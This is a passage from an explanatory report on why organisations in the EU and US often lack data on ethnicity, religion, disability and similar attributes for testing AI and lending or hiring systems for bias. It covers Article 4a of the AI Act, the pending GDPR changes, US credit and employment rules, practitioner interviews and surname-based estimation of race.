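Article 10 still does not specify which biases a provider must look for, which was Van Bekkum's other complaint. A provider could check its data only for bias by sex and age, which it can do without the exception, and argue that this was appropriate for its system. He suggests that regulators or a technical standard could specify which biases to check, and the Commission has asked the European standards organisations for a standard that covers detecting bias and proxy discrimination.

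The amending regulation also lets national bodies that enforce equality law request the documentation that organisations keep under the Act. The requests go through the market surveillance authority, the regulator that supervises AI systems, which must ask the provider or deployer for the documents where necessary. An equality body can use these documents to check whether an employer examined its data for ethnic bias, without receiving anyone's ethnicity.

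### Can Article 4a supply fairness datasets?

Researchers who develop fairness methods need datasets they can share, and Article 4a does not seem to allow for them, judging by the wording of its conditions rather than any ruling. An organisation that collects ethnicity data under the article may not pass it to other parties and must delete it when the work is done. Hofmann published German Credit, but a bank that recorded its borrowers' ethnicity under Article 4a today could not release a file that included it.

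Van Bekkum's analysis of the 2024 text supports this. He reads the ban on access by other parties as ruling out data-sharing platforms, but he thinks a provider may still receive data from a body that lawfully collected them for another purpose, such as a national statistics office.

An organisation might avoid both the deletion rule and the ban on sharing by turning its records into synthetic or anonymous data that nobody can link to a person, because the result is no longer personal data. A bank, for example, could generate synthetic borrowers for its own test and later publish them. This would probably not satisfy researchers, because synthetic records contain only the patterns their maker chose to reproduce, and fairness datasets are meant partly to reveal patterns that nobody expected.

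Researchers usually cannot rely on Article 4a themselves. A team that develops a method and tests it on existing data does not put an AI system on the market or into service, so it is not a provider. The Act also exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, so its permission presumably doesn't apply to them either. This argument has a weak point, because the Act also exempts development work on any system before it reaches the market. Read just as literally, that exemption would stop providers from using Article 4a while they train a model, which is when paragraph 1 is most useful. The legislators cannot have intended that. A researcher could argue for an equally generous reading, but relying on the GDPR's research exception and the national laws that implement it would be safer.

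A university team could work with a provider or deployer, which would collect the data under Article 4a, run the team's code on them and share only the aggregate results. This might produce good studies of particular systems, but other researchers could not check the results against the data, which the provider or deployer would have deleted.

### The pending changes to the GDPR

The Commission published a second package in November 2025, which would amend the GDPR. As ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* explains, a new Article 88c would confirm that organisations can develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests. A new exception in Article 9 would cover special category data that end up in AI training sets.

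This exception would not fix the shortage of data for fairness tests, because anyone who wants to audit a system for discrimination has to seek special category data. A note by the Council of the EU describes the Commission's exception as limited to organisations that do not aim to process such data but find that some remain in their material. Suppose the employer trains its model on 1,000 CVs, and a few applicants mention a church choir or a wheelchair basketball team. The exception would cover those remarks, but it would not let the employer add a question about religion or disability, because the employer would then be seeking the data.

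The member states have since narrowed the exception further. A later note by the presidency of the Council of the EU proposed limiting it to "incidental and residual" processing, and the Council adopted its position on the whole package on 21 October 2026. The result, according to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), is that special category data may be present in training data only incidentally and as a residue, and a company that finds such data must delete them. If it cannot for technical reasons, it must keep them out of the system's outputs and away from third parties.

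Other parts of the Council's text could affect fairness tests indirectly. The rule on legitimate interests, which the Council has renumbered Article 88bis, would strengthen the legal basis that a private employer needs alongside Article 4a. The privacy organisation noyb strongly opposes the rule. In noyb's *AI*, published two days after the Council's decision, its founder Max Schrems calls it a "digital expropriation" of Europeans because companies could use almost any personal data for AI. His objection is about large-scale commercial training, but the rule has no separate provision for tests that protect people.

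The right to object may also expand. At present it applies when an organisation relies on legitimate interests or a public task, but not when it relies on a legal obligation. According to Cornelißen, the Council's text would extend it to all processing for AI, whatever the legal basis. If that is right, applicants could object even to the bias examination that providers must carry out from December 2027, which could make the sample less representative. noyb reads the same passage as only referring to rights that people already have, in which case nothing would change.

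The Council also proposes a new article under which pseudonymised data would not count as personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the people behind them. A researcher could then more easily receive a coded file with an ethnicity column, provided that the organisation sharing it had collected the data on a ground other than Article 4a, such as consent. The data would remain personal for that organisation, so the ban on sharing in Article 4a would still apply to anything collected under that article. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the definition of personal data would keep its present wording; the Commission had wanted to narrow it.

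None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, though the German objections he describes concern cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment rather than sensitive data. Parliament has not settled its own position. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that scores the amendments for their effect on privacy. Rudl expects Parliament to decide in February 2027, and it cannot begin negotiating the final text with the Council and the Commission until it does.

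## Why is the data also missing where the GDPR does not apply?

The United States has no general ban like Article 9 of the GDPR, and no federal law stops an ordinary shop from asking its customers about their ethnicity. Yet American organisations often lack the data needed to test for discrimination. In some sectors, federal rules forbid them to ask, and several of those rules were written to prevent discrimination rather than to protect privacy.

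### Why mortgage lenders must ask and most other lenders may not

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, extended in 1976, forbids lenders to discriminate by sex, marital status, race, national origin and other attributes. Regulation B, which implements the Act, also forbids them to ask about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex unless an exception applies (Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*).

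The Federal Reserve Board, which wrote Regulation B, explained its ban on asking about or recording race in its 2003 revision of the rules, *Equal Credit Opportunity*. It reasoned that lenders who do not have this information are less likely to let race affect their decisions. This is fairness through unawareness, applied to loan officers instead of models. Some consumers told the Board that such questions invade their privacy, but the Board did not base the ban on that. The Board adopted the ban under its general powers, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself does not contain it, so a regulator could lift it without Congress, although some members of Congress disputed this.

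Since 1977 Regulation B has required lenders to record the race or national origin, sex, marital status and age of people who apply to buy or refinance a home, although it otherwise forbids them to collect such data. The Board's only explanation for the difference was that there were specific concerns about discrimination in home lending in the 1970s. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 originally made lenders publish where they lent, because many were taking deposits from older city neighbourhoods and refusing to lend there. In 1989 Congress amended it to require data on applicants' race and sex as well, including for home improvement loans, which Regulation B's requirement did not cover.

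Bogen, Rieke and Ahmed (2020) studied American practice in credit, employment and health care in *Awareness in Practice* and found no obvious reason for treating mortgages and other loans so differently. They think the difference probably results from how two overlapping sets of rules happened to develop.

### What the two rules make it possible to study

| | Home loans | Car loans, credit cards and personal loans |
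|---|---|---|
| May the lender ask about race? | It generally must | Only to test its own compliance |
| Who sees the answers? | Regulators, and the public in edited form | Normally only the lender's testers |
| Can outsiders compare approval rates by race at each lender? | Yes | No |
| Can outsiders compare prices by race? | Yes, for many loans | Only by matching or guessing |

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the effects of this split in *Fair Lending* (2008). Bank regulators told the GAO that the mortgage data helped them identify lenders to examine more closely. For other loans, examiners had to use slower and less reliable methods, such as assuming from a surname that an applicant was Hispanic.

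Researchers had a similar problem. Most studies of small-business lending found that Black owners were refused loans more often, or paid more for them, than white owners with similar credit risk. But these studies relied mainly on a periodic survey of borrowers, which could not show how any particular lender behaved.

The mortgage data also omit some factors a lender may legitimately consider, so a gap in approval rates can prompt an investigation but rarely settles it. Congress reduced this problem by amending the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act through the 2010 Dodd-Frank financial reform law, after GAO suggested in 2009 that it consider adding underwriting data such as credit scores. Bogen and colleagues report that lending to minority and lower-income communities rose markedly by 1992, soon after race reporting began, but add that nobody knows how much of the rise the reporting caused and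 how much it only recorded.

*Racial Disparities in the Auto Loan Market* (Butler, Mayer and Weston, 2023) shows how much work it takes to replace missing data on race. Credit bureau records show people's car loans but not their race, so the study combined them with information about borrowers from mortgage records. Because the two sources share no common identifier, the match relied on the details of each person's mortgage. The study found that approval rates were 1.5 percentage points lower for Black and Hispanic applicants than for white applicants of similar creditworthiness, which it estimates means 80,000 fewer loans a year for minority borrowers. Minority borrowers who did get a loan paid 0.7 percentage points more interest yet defaulted less, other things being equal, which counts against the defence that lenders were only pricing in a higher risk.

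The method covers only people who appear in the mortgage records, so it misses anyone who has never taken out a mortgage, and those are likely to be the poorer borrowers. The results also describe the market as a whole, so a regulator could not use them to identify the lender responsible. Studies that don't use mortgage records usually guess race from surnames and addresses, as a Chicago Fed study of car dealers' interest markups did.

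### The attempts to lift the ban

The Federal Reserve Board twice proposed to let lenders ask applicants for this data. It withdrew its 1995 proposal the following year, after most of the comments opposed it, and said Congress should decide such a politically sensitive question. It tried again in 1999, prompted by the Justice Department and some bank regulators, which cited anecdotal evidence of discrimination, particularly in small-business lending.

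More than 600 of the comments on the 1999 proposal addressed the ban. Most of the federal bank regulators, the Justice Department, consumer groups and small businesses wanted it lifted, while most lenders wanted to keep it. The Board kept it because it feared that some lenders would misuse the data and doubted that the data would be reliable if each lender collected them in its own way. GAO later found that many researchers and regulators rejected the argument about misuse, because a lender who meets a small-business owner in person can already see their race. Most of them shared the doubts about reliability, and several added that only lenders with good records would volunteer, which would bias the results.

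The Board created one exception, the self-test. A lender may ask applicants about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex to check whether it complies with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The lender must tell them why it is asking and that answering is optional. It must keep the answers apart from the loan files, and only the people who run the test may use them. If the lender corrects any likely violation it finds, neither regulators nor applicants can obtain the results.

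These conditions resemble those in Article 4a of the EU AI Act and have a similar drawback for researchers. A lender can use a self-test to find out whether it treats groups unequally, but the test does not produce a dataset that others can examine. A lender that shared its results could lose the legal protection that made the test attractive.

### Employment and health care

Employers had the clearest duty to collect data when Bogen and colleagues described the rules in 2020. Private employers with at least 100 employees had to report the sex and race of their workforce to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission every year. Nearly 70,000 employers did so in 2017, covering more than 50 million employees. If an employee declined to answer, the employer could classify them by appearance. Bogen and colleagues found little criticism of the practice, perhaps because the law requiring it was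 so clear.

These reports count an employer's employees, not its applicants, so they cannot show whether a hiring model is fair. In the running example, our employer's 440 shortlisted applicants include 40 from the minority, or 9%. The model could have shortlisted 40 of 45 minority applicants or 40 of 200. Testing it requires data on everyone who applied. Under a 1965 executive order, federal contractors had to ask applicants about their race and sex, and many other employers asked voluntarily. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which removed the main federal duty to ask.

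In health care, doctors, hospitals and insurers collect much of the data by choice. Hospitals began to record patients' race after 1964 to show that they were not segregated. In 2003 the Institute of Medicine, an advisory body, reported that racial gaps in health persisted and that nobody could detect or reduce them without data on race, ethnicity, language and social position. Insurers then joined a voluntary effort to collect it. Many had not done so before because they believed that asking about race was illegal, until lawyers concluded that it was allowed.

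However, data can be missing even where organisations are allowed to collect it. Health care organisations have struggled to get patients to answer questions about protected attributes, and many supplement the answers with estimates based on names and addresses. Bogen and colleagues suggest that patients distrust the organisations that ask, or fear that someone will use the answers against them.

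The rules in all three sectors developed around banks, employers and hospitals. Online platforms such as job boards and rental sites influence who gets a job or a home, but they seldom receive clear guidance on whether to record users' race, and many have not done so.

### The Privacy Act and the federal agencies

For federal agencies, privacy law does restrict collection. Congress passed the Privacy Act of 1974 after the Watergate scandal, when many Americans feared that the government would build a central file on every citizen. Under the Act, an agency may hold only the personal information it needs for its own purposes, and it may not pass a record to another agency without the person's written consent unless an exception applies. The exceptions include statistical research and "routine use", but none explicitly covers testing for discrimination. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980,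 an agency that wants to add a question to a form generally also needs approval from the White House budget office and must first ask for public comments.

*The Privacy-Bias Tradeoff* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes the US federal government as having practised data minimisation, a principle found in Article 5 of the GDPR, for nearly 50 years. In January 2021 President Biden ordered federal agencies to check whether their programmes served racial and other groups equally. Of the 25 agencies that published plans, 21 named the lack of demographic data as an obstacle.

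Gupta and colleagues also examined ten agencies that handle large numbers of claims. None systematically collected demographic data that it could link to how its programmes performed. Legal barriers stopped four of them from collecting such data for some or all programmes. The patent office did not ask for demographic data because no statute clearly allowed it to. Three other agencies collected patchy data. Only the Social Security Administration and the health department had a systematic approach, and both relied mainly on linking their records to data from elsewhere.

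Some of the workarounds were poor. Staff at the Department of Agriculture judged the race of some applicants by looking at them. The department had forbidden this in 2011, but its software still required an entry in the race field as late as 2019. In a programme that paid $25 billion to farmers hurt by tariffs, staff supplied more than two thirds of the race entries. The housing department collected race data for some disaster grants only from successful applicants, which makes it impossible to calculate any group's success rate.

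Even where data on race exist, the law can keep an agency from using them. The US Census Bureau holds the race of most Americans and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) holds their tax records, but confidentiality laws prevent the IRS from routinely obtaining the census data. The Treasury therefore estimates race statistically. Tax forms could ask for race, but officials fear that some people would then stop filing returns.

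The Privacy Act was only one of the obstacles that Gupta and colleagues found. Regulation B, an anti-discrimination rule, prevented the Department of Agriculture from collecting race data for many farm loans. Old computer systems and staff shortages also contributed to the problem. In an earlier official survey of 79 federal offices, 47 named laws against data sharing as an obstacle, but 66 named regulations and policies, which agencies can often change themselves. The plans are also weak evidence of how much the agencies wanted the data, because a president had just ordered them to take an interest in it. Moreover, 13 of the 25 plans contained at most a partial or generic description of what the agency would do.

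Gupta and colleagues want to keep the Privacy Act but add an exception for linking records to test for bias. Only the office that runs the test would see the demographic data, and that office would be separate from the staff who decide claims. The British monitoring rule and Article 4a rely on much the same separation.

### Religion and disability

The American census asks about race, ethnicity, sex and age, but not religion. The Census Bureau asked about religion in a voluntary sample survey in 1957. In 1976 Congress decided that nobody can be forced to disclose their religious beliefs in a census, and the Bureau has kept the subject out of its questionnaires.

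The US Census Bureau does not ask about religion, which helps to explain why no dataset in Simson and colleagues' corpus records it. Adult and Folktables both consist of census data, so neither could include it. American auditors also cannot estimate religion from official neighbourhood statistics, as they do for race, because no such statistics exist. This is only a partial explanation, because the corpus also includes data from banks, courts and schools.

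The Census Bureau does ask about disability in its annual American Community Survey, which includes questions about difficulty with hearing, seeing, walking and remembering. Some Folktables tables include the answers, so researchers could test for some disability gaps in income and employment, but they rarely do.

Under the US Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, an employer generally may not ask applicants about a disability before making a conditional job offer. Congress wanted to stop employers from rejecting people because of conditions such as epilepsy that an interviewer would not otherwise notice. An employer that follows the general rule learns about disability only from people it has already decided to hire, so it cannot compare the shortlisting rates of disabled and non-disabled applicants.

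Federal contractors have been an exception. Since 2014, rules under the Rehabilitation Act have required them to invite applicants to say whether they have a disability, for monitoring only. The standard form has a single yes-or-no question, which puts a blind applicant and one with diabetes in the same group, though a hiring model that reads CVs might treat them very differently. In July 2025 the Labor Department proposed to abolish the invitation.

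### What changed in 2026

In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B, with effect from 21 July, but kept the ban on asking about race. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes. The regulation no longer recognises disparate impact, the American counterpart of indirect discrimination. Its ban on discouraging people from applying for credit is narrower, and special-purpose credit programmes, which offer loans to disadvantaged groups, face new restrictions.

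The amendment weakens lenders' reasons to collect data, though it does not directly stop them. A lender that fears only claims of intentional discrimination has less reason to look for unintended gaps. The self-test exception may also become harder to use, because the Federal Reserve Board limited it in 2003 to tests designed to determine compliance with the Act and the regulation. If unintended gaps no longer violate either, a lender looking for them is arguably not testing its compliance. The lender could reply that a large gap may be a sign of intentional discrimination, which is still illegal. The new restrictions on special-purpose programmes could also reduce data collection, because lenders may ask about otherwise forbidden attributes to check who is eligible for these programmes.

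Two fair housing and lending charities and two consultancies are challenging the amendment in court, according to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026). They did not ask the judge to suspend it. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, reports that the two sides will file written arguments until 12 January 2027, and predicts an appeal whatever the judge decides.

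A second rule will eventually produce new data. In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress ordered lenders to report on applications from small businesses, including the race, ethnicity and sex of the owners. The CFPB did not finish the rule until 2023, and lawsuits then delayed it. The bureau issued a reduced version on 1 May 2026, and lenders must comply from 1 January 2028, more than 17 years after Congress acted.

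The new version, CFPB's *Small Business Lending Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), covers less in several ways:

- It applies to lenders that make at least 1,000 covered loans in each of two consecutive years, instead of 100.
- It counts a business as small if its annual revenue is at most $1 million, instead of $5 million.
- It leaves out farm loans and merchant cash advances, in which a business sells part of its future takings for cash.
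- Lenders no longer have to report interest rates and other pricing, or their reasons for refusing a loan.

The higher threshold should exclude little lending, since the bureau estimates that lenders above it account for 92 to 93% of small-business loan volume, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The loss of pricing data is more serious. Researchers will be able to compare approval rates by the owner's race, but not the interest that successful applicants pay, although earlier studies suggested that Black owners were at a disadvantage in both. The CFPB defends the cuts as a modest start that will produce better data and disturb lending less, and notes that mortgage reporting also began small and grew over 50 years. NCRC, a coalition of community groups, replies that the cuts save very little because collecting the data never cost much.

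Outsiders may not see individual records until 2029 or later, because the bureau intends to receive a full year of data before deciding how to protect applicants' privacy. Until then, the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act will remain the main source of lender-by-lender data on race in American credit.

Federal policy on other demographic data has also changed. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the order behind the 25 agency plans, so agencies no longer have to carry out the assessments for which they said they lacked data. Another order from the same day directs agencies to remove questions about gender identity and to record sex only as male or female. The small-business rule already reflects this change. According to a comparison by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the 2023 version would have recorded whether a business had LGBTQI+ owners, and the 2026 version does not. The rule still covers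 race, ethnicity and sex because Congress wrote them into the Dodd-Frank Act, which neither the bureau nor the president can amend.

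## Why do organisations not collect the data where they may?

No federal law stops an American social network from asking its users about their race, but technology companies rarely ask. To find out why, Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues interviewed 38 people from 26 organisations for *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020). All had worked on detecting bias in products or knew the rules on demographic data. Most worked for technology companies, and 80% were in the US.

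Almost all of them described the lack of demographic data as a significant barrier. Nearly every company that gathered its own data had information on gender and age, and often used it to look for bias. Outside employment, health care and parts of finance, few had information on race. A product manager in social media said that whenever her team presented a bias assessment, people asked "Where's race?"

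Teams that requested the data had to persuade several other departments. Legal and privacy staff asked whether the data were necessary, which is hard to show in advance because testing for bias is largely experimental. Managers sometimes wanted an expected gain on the company's performance targets, and teams that could not promise one might drop the work. Concern for reputation also discouraged collection. One interviewee said that a company already in trouble over its handling of data could not start asking users whether they were Black or white. But public anger over alleged bias in their services led some companies to begin limited collection.

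These interviews predate the EU AI Act, and the other main study is older still. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 product teams at ten large companies and then surveyed 267 people in the industry. Only 21% of the survey respondents said their team gave fairness a lot or a great deal of priority, and 36% said it gave fairness none. Of the roughly 180 who were asked about auditing without individual demographic data, 70% said tools for it would be very or extremely useful.

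Some teams had tried to build such tools. One hiring company combined names with internet addresses to guess applicants' sex and ethnicity, but decided the guesses were too unreliable to use. Other teams gave up on using regional or organisational statistics because they lacked time. An interviewee in educational software pointed out that a school's overall demographics are a poor guide to a product's users if only the gifted pupils use it.

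Holstein and colleagues deliberately recruited from teams whose products had attracted press coverage for bias, so their interviewees were probably more motivated than most. Later research suggests that practice has improved slowly. *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025), based on interviews with 22 practitioners, reports that few teams have adopted fairness testing and many lack clear guidelines and tools. For *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026), Wang and Groth interviewed 14 practitioners in the EU between April and December 2025. These practitioners mostly tested fairness with improvised scripts, and to fix a gap between groups, they often had to negotiate with managers who wanted the model in use.

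### Forbidden, or only risky?

Few of the people Andrus and colleagues interviewed thought the GDPR completely prevented collecting special category data. Most described a general habit of avoiding the risk. Most also worked in the US, where the GDPR matters only for some of a company's users, but legal teams there had adopted its principles, such as collecting no more data than necessary, as a general standard. The teams were also wary of guessing users' attributes, partly because people who exercised their right to see their data might discover the guesses.

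Interviews are a poor way to separate what the law forbids from what lawyers advise against. Only four of the 38 interviewees had legal or policy roles, and the rest mostly reported what they had been told. When a manager in telecoms said that "we are not allowed to collect such data", the obstacle could have been a law, a company policy or one lawyer's judgment. Some refusals were also legally sound. If applicants' consent is generally invalid in the EU, as van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius argue, a lawyer who stopped a European employer from relying on it was not being overcautious.

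The evidence is clearer for American lenders. For loans other than mortgages, they may ask applicants about race to test their own compliance. But Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), who draw on 35 interviews with engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside suppliers in the financial industry, found in *The Fair Lending Model* that lenders generally don't have self-reported answers. Lenders instead estimate race from surnames and addresses, a method that became standard after the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) indicated that it was acceptable. Black and colleagues argue that this gave lenders a reason to avoid asking. Lenders will act on a clear signal from a regulator, but being legally allowed to ask about race is not enough to make them do so.

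The European evidence is less clear. For *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed providers and deployers between summer 2024 and early 2025. One respondent in recruitment said companies mostly look for bias by gender, age and nationality, and FRA notes that data on religion or sexual orientation usually cannot be collected. Another company used nationality in place of ethnicity because CVs often don't mention ethnicity, which would miss bias against minority applicants who are citizens. A third considered it "a no-brainer" that its matching algorithm had no access to sensitive data. That may be good privacy practice, but the company still needs such data somewhere if it wants to test the algorithm for bias.

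Fear of fines is part of the explanation. An analyst at a transport company told Wang and Groth that a large GDPR fine would probably bankrupt the firm, "so we are extra careful". The analyst also said that the data team expected the legal department to review its procedures, while the legal department assumed that the data team was in control. In a company like that, sensitive data could be missing because nobody worked out whether the law allowed its collection. According to a summary of the FRA report on BioDiritto, an Italian legal website, providers and deployers asked for clear guidance on bias and sensitive data.

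Since July 2026, Article 4a of the AI Act has given EU organisations an exception for bias testing. If they still do not test, that would suggest the reason is caution, cost or indifference rather than the law. What organisations do under the exception is better evidence of their reasons than interviews, and all the interviews described here took place before it applied.

### Why it can be cheaper not to know

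Some of the caution comes from discrimination law. Several people told Andrus and colleagues that their companies feared finding a disparity without a clear plan for correcting it, because the finding could be used against them in court. A lawyer interviewed by Black and colleagues said that a firm can add to its legal risk by running tests that no law requires.

An invented example shows how strong this incentive can be. Suppose the employer with the shortlisting model thinks there is a 50% chance that the model discriminates unlawfully. Losing a claim would cost €1 million. If the model does discriminate, rejected applicants have a 2% chance of proving it without data, but a 50% chance if the court sees an internal test that the employer ignored. A test costs €20,000, and correcting the model costs €100,000 and removes the risk.

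| What the employer does | Test | Expected cost of correction | Expected cost of claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not test | €0 | €0 | €10,000 | €10,000 |
| Tests and corrects any discrimination | €20,000 | €50,000 | €0 | €70,000 |
| Tests and ignores the result | €20,000 | €0 | €250,000 | €270,000 |

An employer that cares only about these costs will not test. Making data collection legal or the test free would not change its decision. With these figures, testing and correcting becomes the cheapest choice once the chance that discrimination comes to light without the employer's help rises above 14%.

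American lending comes close to this second situation. Regulators' examiners routinely visit lenders, without waiting for a complaint, and ask how they prevent discrimination. Everyone Black and colleagues interviewed at a regulated lender described a dedicated fair lending team. One lawyer said the firm worried more about an unpleasant examination than about lawsuits. By contrast, an interviewee who knew the insurance industry had not seen regular testing there and did not expect any unless the law required it.

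This corrects the older picture of fairness testing as a neglected task that depends on enthusiasts, at least for large lenders (the study did not include small ones). But examinations encourage only the testing that examiners ask for. An engineer said lenders mostly tested for race and sex because that satisfied regulators, although the law also protects other groups. Another firm often did not run statistical tests on models that used ordinary credit data, because it was unsure what it would change as a result.

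Organisations also have less incentive to collect the data when regulators lose interest. Before the CFPB amended its lending rules in 2026, it announced that it would no longer supervise for bias based solely on statistical evidence.

Companies are more willing to measure a gap when they know what to do about it. In hiring, practitioners told Andrus and colleagues that the American "80% rule" gave them confidence. Under this rule of thumb, a group's selection rate deserves scrutiny if it is less than four fifths of another group's. The employer's minority rate of 20% is only two fifths of the majority's 50%, so it deserves scrutiny. In health care, a solution need not involve the algorithm. One organisation's model predicted worse outcomes from sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, for patients who spoke English as a second language. Staff traced part of the problem to a lack of information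 about the illness in Spanish. They would have missed this if they had deleted the language field to prevent discrimination.

### Attributes that are hard to record

Some attributes are hard to record even when an organisation has permission and wants to test. Disability is the clearest case, because it covers very different conditions and can change over time. FRA mentions a system that assesses children's reading by tracking their eye movements. This is a problem for both dyslexic and partially sighted children, but for different reasons. A single yes-or-no question, like the one for American federal contractors, would merge these groups. A detailed list would produce groups too small to measure, and the answers might be out of date a year later. Simson and colleagues think it plausible that researchers have put other attributes first because of these difficulties and a fear of oversimplifying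 disability.

Sexual orientation and gender identity raise a different problem, since many people do not disclose them. Suppose 50 of the employer's 1,000 applicants are gay, and the model shortlists 20% of them and 50% of everyone else. Only 25 of the 50 say that they are gay, and the employer counts the other 25 as straight. If the 25 who disclose are typical of all 50, the measured gap is 29 percentage points, close to the true 30. But the estimate is based on only 25 gay applicants, so its margin of error is about 16 points. It could also be wrong without the employer being able to tell, because people who are open about their sexuality may differ in age, profession or place of residence from those who are not.

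Recorded answers can also be ambiguous. Andrus and colleagues describe a social media company that offered "male", "female" and "custom gender", and classed everyone else as "unknown". "Unknown" included people who had refused to answer and people who had never been asked, and "custom gender" did not necessarily mean non-binary. One interviewee said that regulators in finance know that data on sexuality are hard to obtain and do not enforce the ban on discrimination based on sexuality.

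Although religion overlaps with ethnicity, Simson and colleagues give two reasons why testing for ethnic bias cannot replace testing for religious bias. Religious and ethnic discrimination can compound each other, and racial categories can hide religious minorities. American statistics, for example, have traditionally counted people from the Middle East and North Africa as white, so a test for racial bias could place many Muslims in the majority group. A test for ethnic bias would also miss differences in how a model treats Muslims and Christians of the same ethnic origin.

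Property is the exception in this group, because banks and tax offices often know exactly how much people earn and own. Simson and colleagues argue that researchers neglect property partly because people tend to see wealth as a reward for merit and poverty as a personal failing.

In much fairness research, wealth is the outcome to predict, as in the Adult dataset. Some group fairness measures then cannot be used to compare rich and poor people. Equalised odds, for example, compares groups among people with the same true outcome. If that outcome is whether someone is rich, everyone who shares it is in the same group, so there is nothing to compare. Researchers would need a separate outcome, such as loan repayment, to test whether a model treats poor people unfairly.

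Even familiar categories don't fit everyone. An interviewee in hiring complained to Andrus and colleagues that the official American form has six boxes for race and two for gender, which "just doesn't work for a lot of people". More boxes would mean smaller groups, which are harder to measure.

### Do people answer?

One practitioner interviewed by Andrus and colleagues said that lenders' optional surveys on race get very low response rates, but gave no figure. Andrus and colleagues suggest that explaining the purpose more clearly might have raised the rate. The practitioner pointed out, however, that more reliable data could increase the lender's liability. So the low response rate does not necessarily show that borrowers would refuse a better request.

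People answer sensitive questions in some settings. In the 2021 census of England and Wales, 94% of people answered the voluntary question on religion, and 92.5% of those aged 16 or over answered a new voluntary question on sexual orientation. A census has legal confidentiality and a long history, and people already have to fill in the rest of the form. A company that adds a pop-up question to its app has none of these advantages. When one social media company asked its users whether they would share more demographic information to make search results more diverse, most said no because they feared the company would use it to decide what to show them.

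He, Jahangirirad and colleagues (2026), in *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data*, surveyed 833 job seekers in Europe and analysed 795 of the responses. They asked how acceptable people found different ways of collecting sensitive data to check hiring software for bias. Scores run from 0 (least acceptable) to 100 (most acceptable), with 50 as neutral.

| Feature of the scheme | Option | Mean score |
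|---|---|---|
| Who runs the check | Auditors and regulators | 74 |
| | Companies that develop the software | 64 |
| Who stores the data | Research centres | 77 |
| | Non-profit organisations | 73 |
| | Specialised commercial companies | 57 |
| Protection | Anonymised and encrypted | 76 |
| | Also split so that nobody holds all of it | 86 |
| Payment | None | 40 |
| | $5 gift card | 80 |

Trust in the organisation matters, but so does payment. Participants put the protection of their data first and payment near the bottom when they ranked the features directly, but payment had the largest influence when they chose between complete schemes. Payment is an awkward remedy for employers, because the GDPR requires consent to be freely given and a payment may put pressure on people who are short of money.

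Participants preferred a scheme that collected their qualifications and hiring results along with their demographic data (a score of 75) to one that collected demographic data alone (67), so they were not simply trying to give away as little as possible. They also preferred a scheme that would use the data to improve the software as well as to test it. He et al. suggest that people want their data to make a difference, but did not test this explanation.

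The survey results are also somewhat reassuring about uneven response. Non-white participants were more willing than white participants to accept several of the less protective options. For example, they gave anonymisation and encryption alone a score of 80, compared with 74 among white participants. Participants who had experienced discrimination when applying for jobs placed less weight on the privacy mechanism than others did.

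These are attitudes to an imaginary scheme, however, and the participants belonged to an online panel whose members had agreed to answer questions for money. Nearly three quarters had a university education, and everyone had to pass a short test on how the scheme worked. Applicants who have just been rejected by the company that is asking may respond quite differently. He and colleagues cite research in which only 6.1% of people shared data from a health app, while 24% shared Twitter data, so willingness also depends on which data the organisation wants.

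Practitioners suggested ways to earn trust that do not involve money. An outside auditor told Andrus and colleagues that companies could make enforceable public commitments to use the data only for fairness testing. Another interviewee said that trust has to be mutual, so a company that receives the data should at least tell people what the test found. The company would then have to publish results that it may have good financial reasons never to obtain, as the example of the employer shows.

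## Can discrimination be measured without recording the attribute?

An organisation that never asks people about their ethnicity or religion usually still has their names and addresses. An auditor can use these as proxies to guess the attribute and compare outcomes between the guessed groups. American lenders and regulators do this routinely. The guesses are often accurate, but the estimated gap in outcomes can still be far from the true one. To measure this error, the auditor needs self-reported data on the attribute for at least some people.

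### Guessing from a surname and an address

The standard American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It uses census figures on how common each surname is in each racial group and on where each group lives. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, set out the formula. The probability that someone with surname $s$ in area $g$ belongs to group $r$ is

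$$\Pr(r \mid s,g) = \frac{\Pr(g \mid r)\,\Pr(s \mid r)\,\Pr(r)}{\sum_{r'} \Pr(g \mid r')\,\Pr(s \mid r')\,\Pr(r')}$$

Suppose one in five applicants belongs to the ethnic minority. An applicant's surname belongs to 0.4% of minority applicants and 0.1% of majority applicants, and 2% of minority applicants live in her area, compared with 0.5% of majority applicants. Then

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.004 \times 0.2}{0.02 \times 0.004 \times 0.2 + 0.005 \times 0.001 \times 0.8} = 0.8$$

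The surname alone would give a probability of 50%, and so would the address. Together they give 80%.

Multiplying the two clues, surname and address, is correct only if they are unrelated within each group. This fails for broad categories such as the US census's "Asian" group, which includes people of Chinese, Indian, Filipino and Vietnamese descent. An Asian American called Gupta is more likely than others in that group to live in the eastern US. The census also undercounts minorities and goes out of date as people move. An employer's applicants may not resemble the country, so McCartan and colleagues advise using each group's share among the people under study, if it is known, instead of its national share.

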